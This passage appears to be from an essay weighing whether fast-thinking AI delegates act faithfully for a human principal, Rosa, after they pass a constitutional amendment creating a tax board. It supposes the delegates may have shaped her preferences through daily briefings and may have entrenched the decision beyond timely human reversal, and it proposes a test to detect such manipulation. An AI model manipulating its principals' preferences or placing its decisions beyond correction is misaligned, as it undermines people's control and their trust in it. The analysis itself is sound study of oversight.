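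The amendment fails the third test. If Rosa hears about it on Monday and thinks it over until Sunday, the board will have been setting taxes for about 16 subjective years. She can withdraw her delegate's mandate immediately, but the board will stay. Aghion and Tirole call it "contingent delegation" when a principal can stop a project after it has started, at a cost. This power helps only while stopping does less harm than continuing, and here the harm from stopping would grow every day as people and companies made plans that depended on the board.

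Shareholders deal with this by leaving most of a company's business to its directors but keeping formal authority over mergers and changes to the corporate charter. If the assembly likewise had to submit constitutional amendments to a human vote after 30 days, Rosa would have time to read the explanation, argue about it with her neighbours and vote. But the delegates would wait 82 subjective years, and by then some of them might no longer want the deal they had made.

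The fourth test depends on how Rosa came to care more about income than about elections. If she said so when she appointed her delegate, the preference is probably her own. But suppose it developed over six months of daily briefings, and only 45% of people whose delegates never discuss politics with them support the board. If everyone had supported the board at that rate, the amendment would have failed.

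The briefings might have contained good arguments, so that gap alone wouldn't prove manipulation. Testers could check by giving the unbriefed group the best arguments on both sides, written by someone other than the delegates. If support in that group rose to around 70%, the briefings probably persuaded people with arguments they would have accepted from anyone. If it stayed at 45%, the amendment would still match what most people wanted on Monday, but only because their delegates had led enough of them to want it.
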